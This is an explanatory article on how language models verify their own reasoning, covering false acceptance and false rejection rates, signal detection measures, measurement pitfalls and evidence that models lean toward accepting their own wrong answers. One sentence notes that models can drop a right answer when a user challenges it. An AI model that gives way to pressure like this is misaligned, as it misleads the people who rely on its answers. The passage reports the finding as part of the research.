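# Optimistic and pessimistic self-verification in language models: the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections

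## What does it mean for a model to check its own work optimistically or pessimistically?

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought" (CoT), before they give an answer. Many also check their own reasoning by judging whether a step or answer in it is right, which is called self-verification. An optimistic verifier tends to accept, so it passes nearly all correct work but also many errors. A pessimistic verifier tends to reject, so it catches most errors but also discards a good deal of correct work. Either kind can be good or bad at telling correct work from errors.

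### The loop

In the simplest form of self-verification, a model proposes a step or an answer, judges it, and then either accepts it and moves on or rejects it and tries again. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, built a nearly minimal version using networks of a few million parameters that multiply integers and fill in Sudoku grids. After each step, the network outputs a tick or a cross. If it outputs a cross, the problem stays as it was before the step, and the network samples another step. It doesn't write an explanation or try to repair the rejected step.

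Larger systems add more steps between the verdict and the retry. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline for International Mathematical Olympiad problems in which a model writes a solution, improves it once, and then, under a different prompt, lists the solution's errors and gaps. The model uses that list to revise the solution, then checks it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes the model's own score the stopping rule. One model writes a proof, scores it, and keeps revising until it gives itself full marks or runs out of attempts. This required training, because a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go had tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws,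 which is optimism in the sense used here.

In such a loop, a false acceptance ends the search on a wrong answer or carries a bad step into everything built on it, while a false rejection leads to another attempt, which may be worse than the one it replaces. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances when a generator queries it repeatedly. For example, if a verifier accepts 6% of wrong answers and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong answers is 46%.

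### Four outcomes and two error rates

Each verdict has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the work was in fact right.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work is right | true positive | false negative (false rejection) |
| Work is wrong | false positive (false acceptance) | true negative |

The false acceptance rate, e+, is the share of wrong items that the verifier accepts. The false rejection rate, e−, is the share of right items that it rejects. Neither is a share of all verdicts. The true positive rate is 1 − e−, and the true negative rate is 1 − e+. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in training, expresses the same two rates as conditional probabilities, namely the probability of acceptance given a wrong response and of rejection given a right one.

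Sorting verdicts into the four cells requires an oracle, a trusted source of true labels such as an answer key, a rule-based program or a panel of human experts. The choice of oracle can change a verifier's e+ even when the verifier stays the same. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the standard is valid reasoning. Accepting it is not an error if the standard is the final answer alone.

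The literature also uses "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways, because "positive" can mean either that a proof is accepted or that it contains an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, run several checks on a proof and reject it if any check finds a flaw. They call a sound proof rejected this way a false negative. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use nearly the same procedure and the same rejection rule, but they take "contains error" as the positive class and so call the same mistake a false positive. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, call it a false alarm. Some papers are also internally inconsistent. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, have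 a table that labels a correct rejection a "true negative" and a wrong acceptance a "false negative", and Yu and colleagues attach e+ and e− to the wrong names in one sentence. From here on, "positive" means "accepted", whatever term the cited paper uses.

### An example with 200 answers

Suppose a model has answered 200 questions, 150 of them correctly, for a base rate of 75%. Two verifiers check the answers. Verifier A accepts 141 of the right answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Verifier B accepts 90 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones.

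| | Verifier A (optimistic) | Verifier B (pessimistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 150 | 141 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | 30 | 3 |
| False rejection rate, e− | 6% | 40% |
| False acceptance rate, e+ | 60% | 6% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| Precision of acceptance | 82.5% | 96.8% |

B is right less often than A, and less often even than a checker that accepts everything unread, which would score 75%. But B has much higher precision of acceptance, the share of accepted answers that are right. Only 3 of the 93 answers B accepts are wrong, compared with 30 of A's 171. A's rejections are more reliable, since only 9 of the 29 answers it rejects are right, compared with 60 of B's 107. Someone who plans to publish whatever the checker accepts should want B, though A may well be preferable if each new attempt is expensive.

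The ranking by overall accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose both verifiers keep the same error rates but the questions are harder, so that only 50 of the 200 answers are right. A's verdicts are then correct 53.5% of the time and B's 85.5%. The precision of A's acceptances falls to 34%, while B's remains higher at 77%.

### Lean and discrimination

We can picture a verifier as giving each answer a score and accepting those above a cutoff. Right answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Raising the cutoff therefore rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones, and lowering it accepts more of both. The position of the cutoff is the verifier's lean toward optimism or pessimism. Its discrimination is the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within each. If the scores are fixed, moving the cutoff can only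 reduce false acceptances by adding false rejections, or the reverse. Reducing both requires scores that separate the groups better.

This distinction comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, where the two quantities are called criterion and sensitivity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to deciding when a language model should act. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) objects that the usual measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy don't separate the two.

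Verifiers A and B differ in both lean and discrimination. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, raising A's cutoff until it accepted only 6% of wrong answers, as B does, would make it reject 60% of right ones. B rejects 40%. Most of the difference between the verifiers is in lean, but this 20-point gap reflects B's better discrimination, and A could not match both of B's error rates at any cutoff.

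Real verifiers show the same trade-off. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "strictness" for a verifier's tendency to accept or reject, calling a checker "under-critical" if it misses errors and "over-critical" if it rejects correct steps. When they altered a verifier's internal activations to make it uniformly stricter, it found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. Making it more lenient had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues studied how models check scientific claims rather than their own reasoning. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five sets of instructions, ranging from permissive to strict. When they plotted correct claims accepted against incorrect claims accepted, the results formed a smooth curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special instructions, fell on it. They conclude that the two models differ in their default threshold,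 not in reasoning ability. One data point for the second model is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it does show how a checker can look more careful when it is only stricter.

A single error rate cannot show whether a model has changed its threshold for accepting solutions or its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked three open-weight models to check mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked as correct. When the context already contained an earlier, finished exchange of checking and repair, the share of these solutions that the models wrongly flagged fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. Either a more lenient threshold or better discrimination could produce this drop. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran the models on 929 solutions containing errors,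 and the two error rates together showed that the threshold had become more lenient in all 15 combinations, with no detectable gain in discrimination. Their test was less sensitive to a gain in discrimination than to a shift in threshold, so it may have missed a small improvement.

### What a coin achieves

A checker that ignores the answer and accepts at random with probability p gives a natural zero point for discrimination. It accepts a share p of the wrong answers, so e+ = p, and rejects a share 1 − p of the right ones, so e− = 1 − p. The two rates add up to 1 for any p. At p = 50%, both are 50%, and a checker that accepts everything has e+ = 100% and e− = 0. Changing p makes the checker more optimistic or more pessimistic, but no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its approval also carries no information about an answer. If 75% of all the answers are right, about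 75% of those it accepts are right too.

The opposite extreme, a checker that rejects everything, occurs in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch, about a third of the 222 programs rejected every case they received, and these programs produced over 93% of all the false rejections. An average e− for the batch would suggest a moderately strict checker and hide the programs that reject everything.

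The further the sum of the two rates falls below 1, therefore, the better the verifier is than a coin flip. Gupta and Joshi use this gap, known as Youden's index, as a measure in its own right. The sum is 66% for A and 46% for B. A sum above 1 would mean that the verdicts are informative but reversed, so swapping "accept" and "reject" would improve them.

Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning with unlimited attempts, rejecting and retrying steps is at least as accurate as not checking them exactly when the verifier's two error rates, e+ and e−, sum to at most 1. At a sum of 1, the verifier is no better than a coin flip, so the steps it accepts are right no more often than the steps proposed. Any verifier better than a coin flip improves accuracy in this model, which is a low bar, but the model ignores the compute that retries use.

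A model's verdicts on its own answers can have high overall accuracy while barely separating right answers from wrong ones. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports first-attempt verdicts on 500 competition mathematics problems for models trained to check themselves. The model built on Llama 3.1 70B got 385 problems right and accepted all 385, but it also accepted 100 of its 115 wrong answers. The model built on Llama 3.1 8B got 295 right, of which it rejected 29, and it accepted 70 of its 205 wrong answers. Both models were correct in 80% of their verdicts, and 79% of the answers each accepted were right. But 77% of the larger model's answers were right before any checking, so its accepted answers were right only about two points more often. For the smaller model, the figure rose from 59% to 79%. The false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to 87%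 for the larger model and 44% for the smaller one, compared with 100% for a coin flip.

### How training enters

A model's lean and its discrimination both come partly from training, where two methods matter most. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce example outputs, which can include verdicts. For example, Yu and colleagues sampled steps from their networks, had a rule-based checker label each step as right or wrong, and trained the networks to predict the labels.

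In reinforcement learning, the model generates solutions, each solution receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded solutions more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is not. A process reward scores each step of the solution, as the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) explains.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, those two each score about +1.7 and the other six each score about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical, so every score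 is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

When Yu and colleagues apply GRPO to a self-verifying network, the network's verdicts on its own work are part of the sampled solution, but the reward depends only on the final answer. A verdict is therefore rewarded when it helps the network reach a right answer, even if the verdict is wrong. Training could then make the network more optimistic or pessimistic without making it better at telling correct work from incorrect work.

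## How are the two error rates measured?

To measure the two error rates, researchers sample solutions from the model, label each one right or wrong with an oracle, and collect the model's own verdicts. They then compute the false acceptance rate over the wrong solutions and the false rejection rate over the right ones, and estimate the uncertainty in each rate.

### Sampling, labels and verdicts

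The solutions should come from the model that will judge them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to write solutions and to verify them. For each problem, it drew 64 solutions from each model and kept eight, four right and four wrong when the 64 included enough of each. Without this balancing, a model that gets 95% of questions right would supply only 10 wrong answers in 200, and its e+ would be estimated from only those 10. Taking right and wrong answers from the same problem also prevents a verifier from scoring well just by recognizing hard problems, where any answer is more likely to be wrong.

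Balancing the test set makes half the answers correct by design, so overall accuracy and the precision of acceptance no longer reflect the model's ordinary output. The two error rates are less affected, because each is calculated from only the correct or only the incorrect answers. But they can still shift, because the balanced sample gives extra weight to the few correct answers to hard problems and the few incorrect answers to easy ones.

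The oracle depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They checked answers against a key when a problem had a single answer, and against the rules of the puzzle when it could have several, as in Sudoku. Zhou and colleagues matched answers with a program called Math-Verify and added a language model as a second grader to catch right answers that the program rejects. Proofs have no final answer to match, so in *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, which took over 500 hours.

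In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about medical images. To collect the verdicts, they freeze each answer and show it to the same model in a fresh context, with the image and the question but without the reference answer. The fresh context matters because earlier conversation can shift a model's threshold, as it did in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiments. However, error rates from this separate check may not carry over to verdicts that a model gives while reasoning. Yu and colleagues measure the error rates of those verdicts directly, by running an oracle alongside the network while it works on a problem.

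Verdicts also depend on the model's generation settings. Cacioli varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, across 168,000 trials with three models. Both discrimination and lean changed with temperature, so comparing two verifiers requires the same settings for both.

Some verdicts are unreadable, for instance because the model runs out of space before giving one. Zhou and colleagues count each of these as half an acceptance and half a rejection. If 10% of the verdicts in each class are unreadable, this rule alone contributes five percentage points to each of e+ and e−. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, dropped theirs, which is harmless because only nine of 4,560 were unreadable. Dropping them would matter more for a verifier that tends to run out of space on wrong solutions, since e+ would then leave out the cases that were hardest for it.

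### Rates and their uncertainty

Dividing by all verdicts, instead of by only the wrong answers or only the correct ones, can badly distort an error rate. In the earlier example with 200 answers, Verifier A's 30 false acceptances were 60% of the wrong answers but only 15% of all verdicts, so a reader who took the 15% for e+ would underestimate it by a factor of four. Yu and colleagues also use the larger denominator when they formally define e+ as the probability that a network proposes a wrong step and accepts it, which is a share of all proposed steps. However, their theorem about the sum of the two rates holds only if e+ is a share of the wrong steps, and their other formulas use it that way.

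The precision of each rate depends on the number of answers in its class. Verifier B's e+ of 6% comes from only 50 wrong answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. Its e− of 40% comes from 150 right answers, and its interval, from about 33% to 48%, is narrower relative to the rate.

These intervals assume that the verdicts are independent, but verdicts on the same problem usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight solutions to the same question. If a self-verifier's errors were that closely correlated, eight verdicts would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Chen and colleagues had thousands of judgments but only 19 tasks, so they treated the task as the unit of analysis. One of their methods was the bootstrap, in which they drew 19 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed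 the result. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. For step-level verdicts, it would make sense to resample whole problems for the same reason.

Comparing error rates before and after training is also difficult because the trained model writes different solutions. If its remaining mistakes are subtler, e+ can rise even though the model judges any given solution exactly as before. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. An experimenter can separate the two effects by having both versions of the model judge both sets of solutions.

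### Why accuracy misleads

When nearly all of a model's answers are right, a verifier's accuracy mostly measures how rarely it rejects an answer. Suppose 95% of the answers are right. A verifier that accepts everything is then correct in 95% of its verdicts. A verifier with e+ and e− both at 10% is correct in only 90%, although it rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 99.4% of the answers it accepts are right.

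Equal numbers of right and wrong items remove this problem, but accuracy still combines a verifier's tendency to accept or reject with its ability to tell right from wrong. Chen and colleagues asked five language models to audit restaurant recommendations made by another system. Half the recommendations were right and half contained a planted error. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the system had supposedly checked it, the auditors' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught at least 99% of the errors, but the share of right recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Someone who saw only the accuracy might look for a more capable auditor, even though the auditors had become stricter and were no worse at spotting errors.

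### Summary measures

Several measures combine the two rates without using the base rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which equals 1 − (e+ + e−)/2. It therefore carries the same information as the sum e+ + e−. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two rates:

balanced F1 = 2 × (1 − e−) × (1 − e+) / [(1 − e−) + (1 − e+)]

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a very high true positive rate cannot make up for a very low true negative rate.

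Signal detection theory puts one number on discrimination, d′, and another on lean, the criterion c. In the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives, with "accept" as the positive verdict, they are:

d′ = z(1 − e−) − z(e+)

c = −[z(1 − e−) + z(e+)] / 2

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The criterion c measures how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between the scores of right and wrong answers. A negative c means a bias towards yes, and a positive c means a bias towards no.

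The table applies these measures to Verifiers A and B, to a verifier that accepts everything, and to a fair coin.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Accepts everything | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 75% base rate | 80.5% | 68.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced F1 | 56% | 73% | 0% | 50% |
| e+ + e− | 66% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| d′ | 1.30 | 1.81 | undefined | 0 |
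| c | −0.90 | +0.65 | minus infinity | 0 |

A has higher accuracy, but B has higher balanced accuracy, balanced F1 and d′. The verifier that accepts everything has the same balanced accuracy as the coin flip, but its balanced F1 is zero because it never rejects a wrong answer.

Balanced F1 therefore partly penalizes a verifier for leaning toward accepting or rejecting. In Pandit and colleagues' step-level test, Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% and a balanced F1 of 18.4%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and rejected about 10% of the wrong ones. Its balanced F1 is far below the 50% a coin flip would get, but its error rates add up to 91%, so it separates right from wrong slightly better than a coin flip does. Reporting both error rates would make this clear. Balanced F1 also doesn't show which way a verifier leans, since swapping the two rates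 would give the same score.

The name "F1" is also ambiguous. Ordinary F1, which Lu and colleagues report alongside other measures, combines the true positive rate with precision rather than with the true negative rate. When 75% of answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything scores 86% on ordinary F1 and zero on balanced F1. Pandit and colleagues point out that ProcessBench, an earlier test of error detection, uses the balanced version but calls it "F1".

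Of these measures, only d′ is meant to stay constant when the cutoff moves. Balanced accuracy does not. If B's scores form two bell curves of equal width, a neutral cutoff would raise its balanced accuracy from 77% to about 82%, with no gain in discrimination. In the restaurant audits, d′ went from 2.42 without an account of the checking to 2.68 with the most elaborate one, while c moved from 0.94 to 1.58. (Chen and colleagues treat "reject" as the positive verdict, so their values of c have the opposite sign.)

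But d′ stays constant only if the scores of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, which can't be tested with a single pair of error rates. Calculating it also requires both rates to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of "yes" verdicts and 1 to each total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can spot AI teammates. When the classes differ in size, however, this correction produces a nonzero d′ even for a verifier that accepts every answer. With 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the corrected rates are 150.5/151 and 50.5/51, and d′ is 0.38 instead of 0. A small d′ from a verifier that accepts almost every answer is therefore weak evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

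Two other measures do depend on the base rate. Jin and colleagues measure lean as the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of items. For A this gives +10.5% when 150 of the 200 answers are right and +43.5% when only 50 are, although A's error rates are the same in both cases. This measure shows which mistake is more common in a particular set of answers, while c better describes the verifier itself.

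Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the precision of acceptance minus the share of answers that are right before any checking. If b is that share, then:

precision = b(1 − e−) / [b(1 − e−) + (1 − b)e+]

The gain is 7.5 points for A, 21.8 for B and zero for a verifier that accepts everything. It predicts how much accuracy improves if the model keeps sampling answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on attempts. When Lu and colleagues ran this loop on 144 pairs of models, the prediction was closer to the actual improvement with ten attempts than with three. The gain doesn't account for the compute those attempts use, so it can be large even for a verifier that rejects most correct answers.

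### Steps and whole answers

A verifier can judge each step or the whole solution, and error rates at the two levels are not interchangeable. Suppose a solution has ten correct steps, and the verifier wrongly rejects each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. It accepts all ten with a probability of 0.97^10, or about 74%, so it rejects at least one step in about 26% of such solutions. This share is lower if the errors tend to fall on the same solutions, but it cannot be below 3%.

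The same arithmetic lowers false acceptances. Suppose a ten-step solution has one wrong step, and the verifier accepts wrong steps 40% of the time. It passes the solution only if it accepts the wrong step and all nine right ones, which happens about 30% of the time. A verifier therefore looks more pessimistic when measured on whole answers than on individual steps. However, it rejects some of the wrong solutions because of a step that was correct.

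To find out how often that happens, researchers can ask the model to locate the error. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% for whole solutions but 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. Scores also depend on how the question is asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5% when asked directly for the first wrong step, and 66.1% when asked for a verdict on every step, which the researchers then used to identify the first error. In a similar check, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of correct rejections in their audits named the requirement that the recommendation violated.

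The base rate also differs between steps and whole solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right in *Hard2Verify*, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. The grading rule contributes to this, because Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself follows correctly. A verifier that judges each step on its own would accept such steps, and the benchmark would count them as false acceptances.

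### Items that distort the rates

Testing verifiers on a shared set of solutions written by another model is useful for comparing them, but it may understate how often a model accepts its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models correct errors in text supplied from outside but miss errors in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Jin and colleagues likewise find that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier to find than the ones a model makes naturally. The near-perfect detection in the restaurant audits was of planted errors, and the evidence against each one was always in view.

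A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and in the next line states the right answer, 73. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 solutions with right answers (6.6%) had very low-quality reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) finds that most of the flaws in such solutions are logical fallacies and guesses.

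Solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning matter when the labels come from an answer key but the verifier judges the reasoning. If 6.6% of right answers rest on bad reasoning, a verifier that judges reasoning perfectly would reject all of them, and its measured e− would be 6.6% even though it made no mistakes. The verifier therefore needs to be instructed to judge the same thing that the oracle labels.

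Retries in a self-verification loop can also inflate a measured error rate. Suppose a network proposes a correct step at each of 100 points and rejects five of them. At one of the five it gets stuck, proposing and rejecting the same step 60 more times. Counting every verdict gives 65 rejections out of 160, or 41%, although the network misjudged only 5% of the steps. Yu and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first attempt at each point.

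The first-attempt rate doesn't cover the loop's later attempts. A rejected step is a sign that the network may be having trouble at that point, so e− can be higher when it tries again. Yu and colleagues analyze this case in theory and find that e− must then meet a stricter limit before checking improves accuracy. A full account would give the first-attempt rates and, separately, how often the loop gets stuck.

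### Faulty labels

All of these rates assume that the oracle is correct, but oracles are sometimes wrong. Programs that compare answers often reject correct ones because of their format. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that such programs had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. If such a program supplies the labels, a self-verifier that accepts these correct answers is counted as making false acceptances.

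Oracle errors distort the measured rates most when one class is small. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right, and the oracle mislabels 19 (2%) of the right answers as wrong. The "wrong" class then contains 50 wrong answers and 19 right ones. A perfect verifier accepts those 19, so its measured e+ is 19/69, or about 28%. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so even an oracle that is nearly always correct can make an excellent verifier look optimistic.

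Errors in human labels can make a verifier look pessimistic. Huang and colleagues manually reviewed proofs that human graders had marked right but that their pessimistic, multi-check procedure had rejected. They sorted the cases by whether the verifier had found a critical error that the graders had missed, a minor and easily fixed error, or no real error.

| Verifier | Cases reviewed | No real error | Minor error | Critical error |
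|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Many of the apparent false rejections by the three stronger models were therefore correct. Huang and colleagues write that "most" were, which is true of the three models combined (27 of 50) but not of GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini alone. Rejecting a proof for minor errors still counts as a false rejection, because the verifiers were instructed to accept proofs with only small, easily fixed flaws.

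On the full set of 1,000 proofs, GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of those that the graders had marked correct. If the 20 reviewed cases are typical, half of these rejections were justified, and its real e− is about 8%. The review changes almost nothing for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A benchmark with faulty labels therefore understates the lead of a strong verifier over a weak one, and does so more as verifiers become more accurate than the people who wrote the labels.

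However, Huang and colleagues reviewed only one kind of disagreement: proofs that the graders had marked right and the verifier had rejected. They assumed that when the verifier accepted a proof the graders had marked wrong, it had usually missed a real error. Checking only the rejections can lower the measured e−, but it cannot reveal cases where the verifier was right to accept a proof. A balanced review would sample disagreements in both directions and also some of the cases where grader and verifier agree, since both can miss the same error.

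Researchers don't always check such cases. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which studies one model reviewing another's work, counts 1,995 false alarms by the reviewing models. Its scoring rule treats a finding as a false alarm even when it correctly identifies a pre-existing defect. The reviewers rated 54.7% of these false alarms as major or critical, and nobody had inspected them by hand to see how many were real defects.

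## Do models lean towards accepting their own work?

Most language models lean towards accepting their own work, at least before they are trained to check it. When asked for a verdict, they typically accept wrong answers at a higher rate than they reject right ones. But the lean varies greatly between models, and a model can abandon a right answer when a user challenges it.

### How strong is the lean?

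Jin and colleagues found that six small open-weight models leaned strongly towards accepting their own answers to medical questions about images. Across five datasets, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, and the false acceptance rate (e+) was higher than the false rejection rate (e−) in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Balanced accuracy averaged about 55%, which implies an e− of about 19%. The two error rates therefore added up to about 90%, compared with 100% for a coin flip, so the models could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

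The same study tested whether less accurate verifiers are more optimistic, using the bias measure introduced earlier (false acceptances minus false rejections, as a share of all answers). For every 10 percentage points of additional verifier error, bias rose by 12.3 points (p < .001). But e+ rose by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = .116).

The two results can differ because bias depends on the base rate. In the example with 200 answers, making the questions harder raised Verifier A's bias from +10.5% to +43.5% and its total error from 19.5% to 46.5%, even though e+ and e− stayed the same. The stronger of the two results may therefore only reflect that the models got more questions wrong on some datasets, so it isn't good evidence that a less accurate verifier is more likely to accept any given wrong answer.

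Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a verifier error are 56.2 times higher when the answer is wrong than when it is right. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so this ratio compares the odds of a false acceptance with the odds of a false rejection. It measures how strongly the verifier leans towards accepting answers, not how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, since a weighted coin that accepted 88% of all answers would have about the same ratio. The average error rates above give a ratio of only about 10. The 56.2 is an adjusted estimate from individual verdicts, and adjusted odds ratios are usually larger than ratios calculated from averages.

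Medical images may be an unusually bad case. Five models accepted their own wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Their counterexample, AceMath-7B-RM, is a model trained to score solutions, and it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to catch.

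Stronger models are less optimistic when verifying olympiad-level proofs. The two error rates in the table are calculated from the balanced accuracy and balanced F1 that Pandit and colleagues report for single steps. The calculation assumes that every verifier leaned towards accepting, which is the pattern they describe. The steps come from solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

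| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted, e+ | Right steps rejected, e− |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| o3 | 38% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% |

e+ more than quadruples from the top of the table to the bottom, while e− falls slightly. The weaker verifiers reject both correct and incorrect steps less often. One plausible reason is that a verifier rejects a step only when it finds a fault, so a model that can't find faults accepts nearly everything. If so, much of the optimism comes from a lack of skill rather than a bias towards accepting the work.

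### Easy problems and strong authors

A verifier's error rates also depend on the problem and on which model wrote the solution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge their own and each other's solutions to 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

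Verifiers accepted more of the right solutions as problems became easier, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no consistent trend. This seems to happen because models often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. On a hard problem, their own answer is more likely to be wrong, and they then reject a right one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having a second model read GPT-4o's explanations for its verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

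The author's strength mattered more for wrong solutions. The researchers used only problems that every author had solved incorrectly at least once, to keep difficulty from distorting this comparison. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak author, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak authors' wrong solutions more often contradicted themselves, contained basic arithmetic errors or lacked a final answer. Strong authors tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason coherently from it.

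This supports the idea that verifiers accept errors because the errors are plausible, although the evidence is a correlation. A direct test would add an obvious slip to a strong model's wrong solution, without changing its main mistake, and see whether verifiers then rejected it.

The finding is a problem for self-checking, because the same model writes and checks the answer. A better solver is usually a better verifier, but its errors are also subtler. The averages in *Variation in Verification* can't show which effect is larger in self-checking, because only 15 of the 225 pairings of author and verifier are self-checks.

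Lu and colleagues examined self-checks separately. Among 21 models, the better solvers accepted a larger share of wrong answers than the weaker ones when checking their own answers or those from the same model family. They accepted a slightly smaller share when the answers came from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, gained almost no accuracy from using their own verdicts to filter their answers.

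One possible explanation is that these models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A wrong answer that has passed one check may well pass another by the same model. The researchers did not test this explanation by suppressing the first check, so it remains a hypothesis.

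Zhou and colleagues used the reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. Like the other models, both accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and caught fewer errors in solutions written by stronger models. But they also caught more errors as problems became easier, which the other models did not. This suggests that longer reasoning helps find errors mainly on problems the verifier can solve.

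In Pandit and colleagues' proof-checking results, which include self-checks by three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's work, so Gemini probably missed its own errors because they were hard to find, not because it favored its own work.

All three models were more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. This is a weak test, however, because a model that accepted every step it wrote would be exactly as accurate at judging the steps as at writing them.

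### Abandoning right answers

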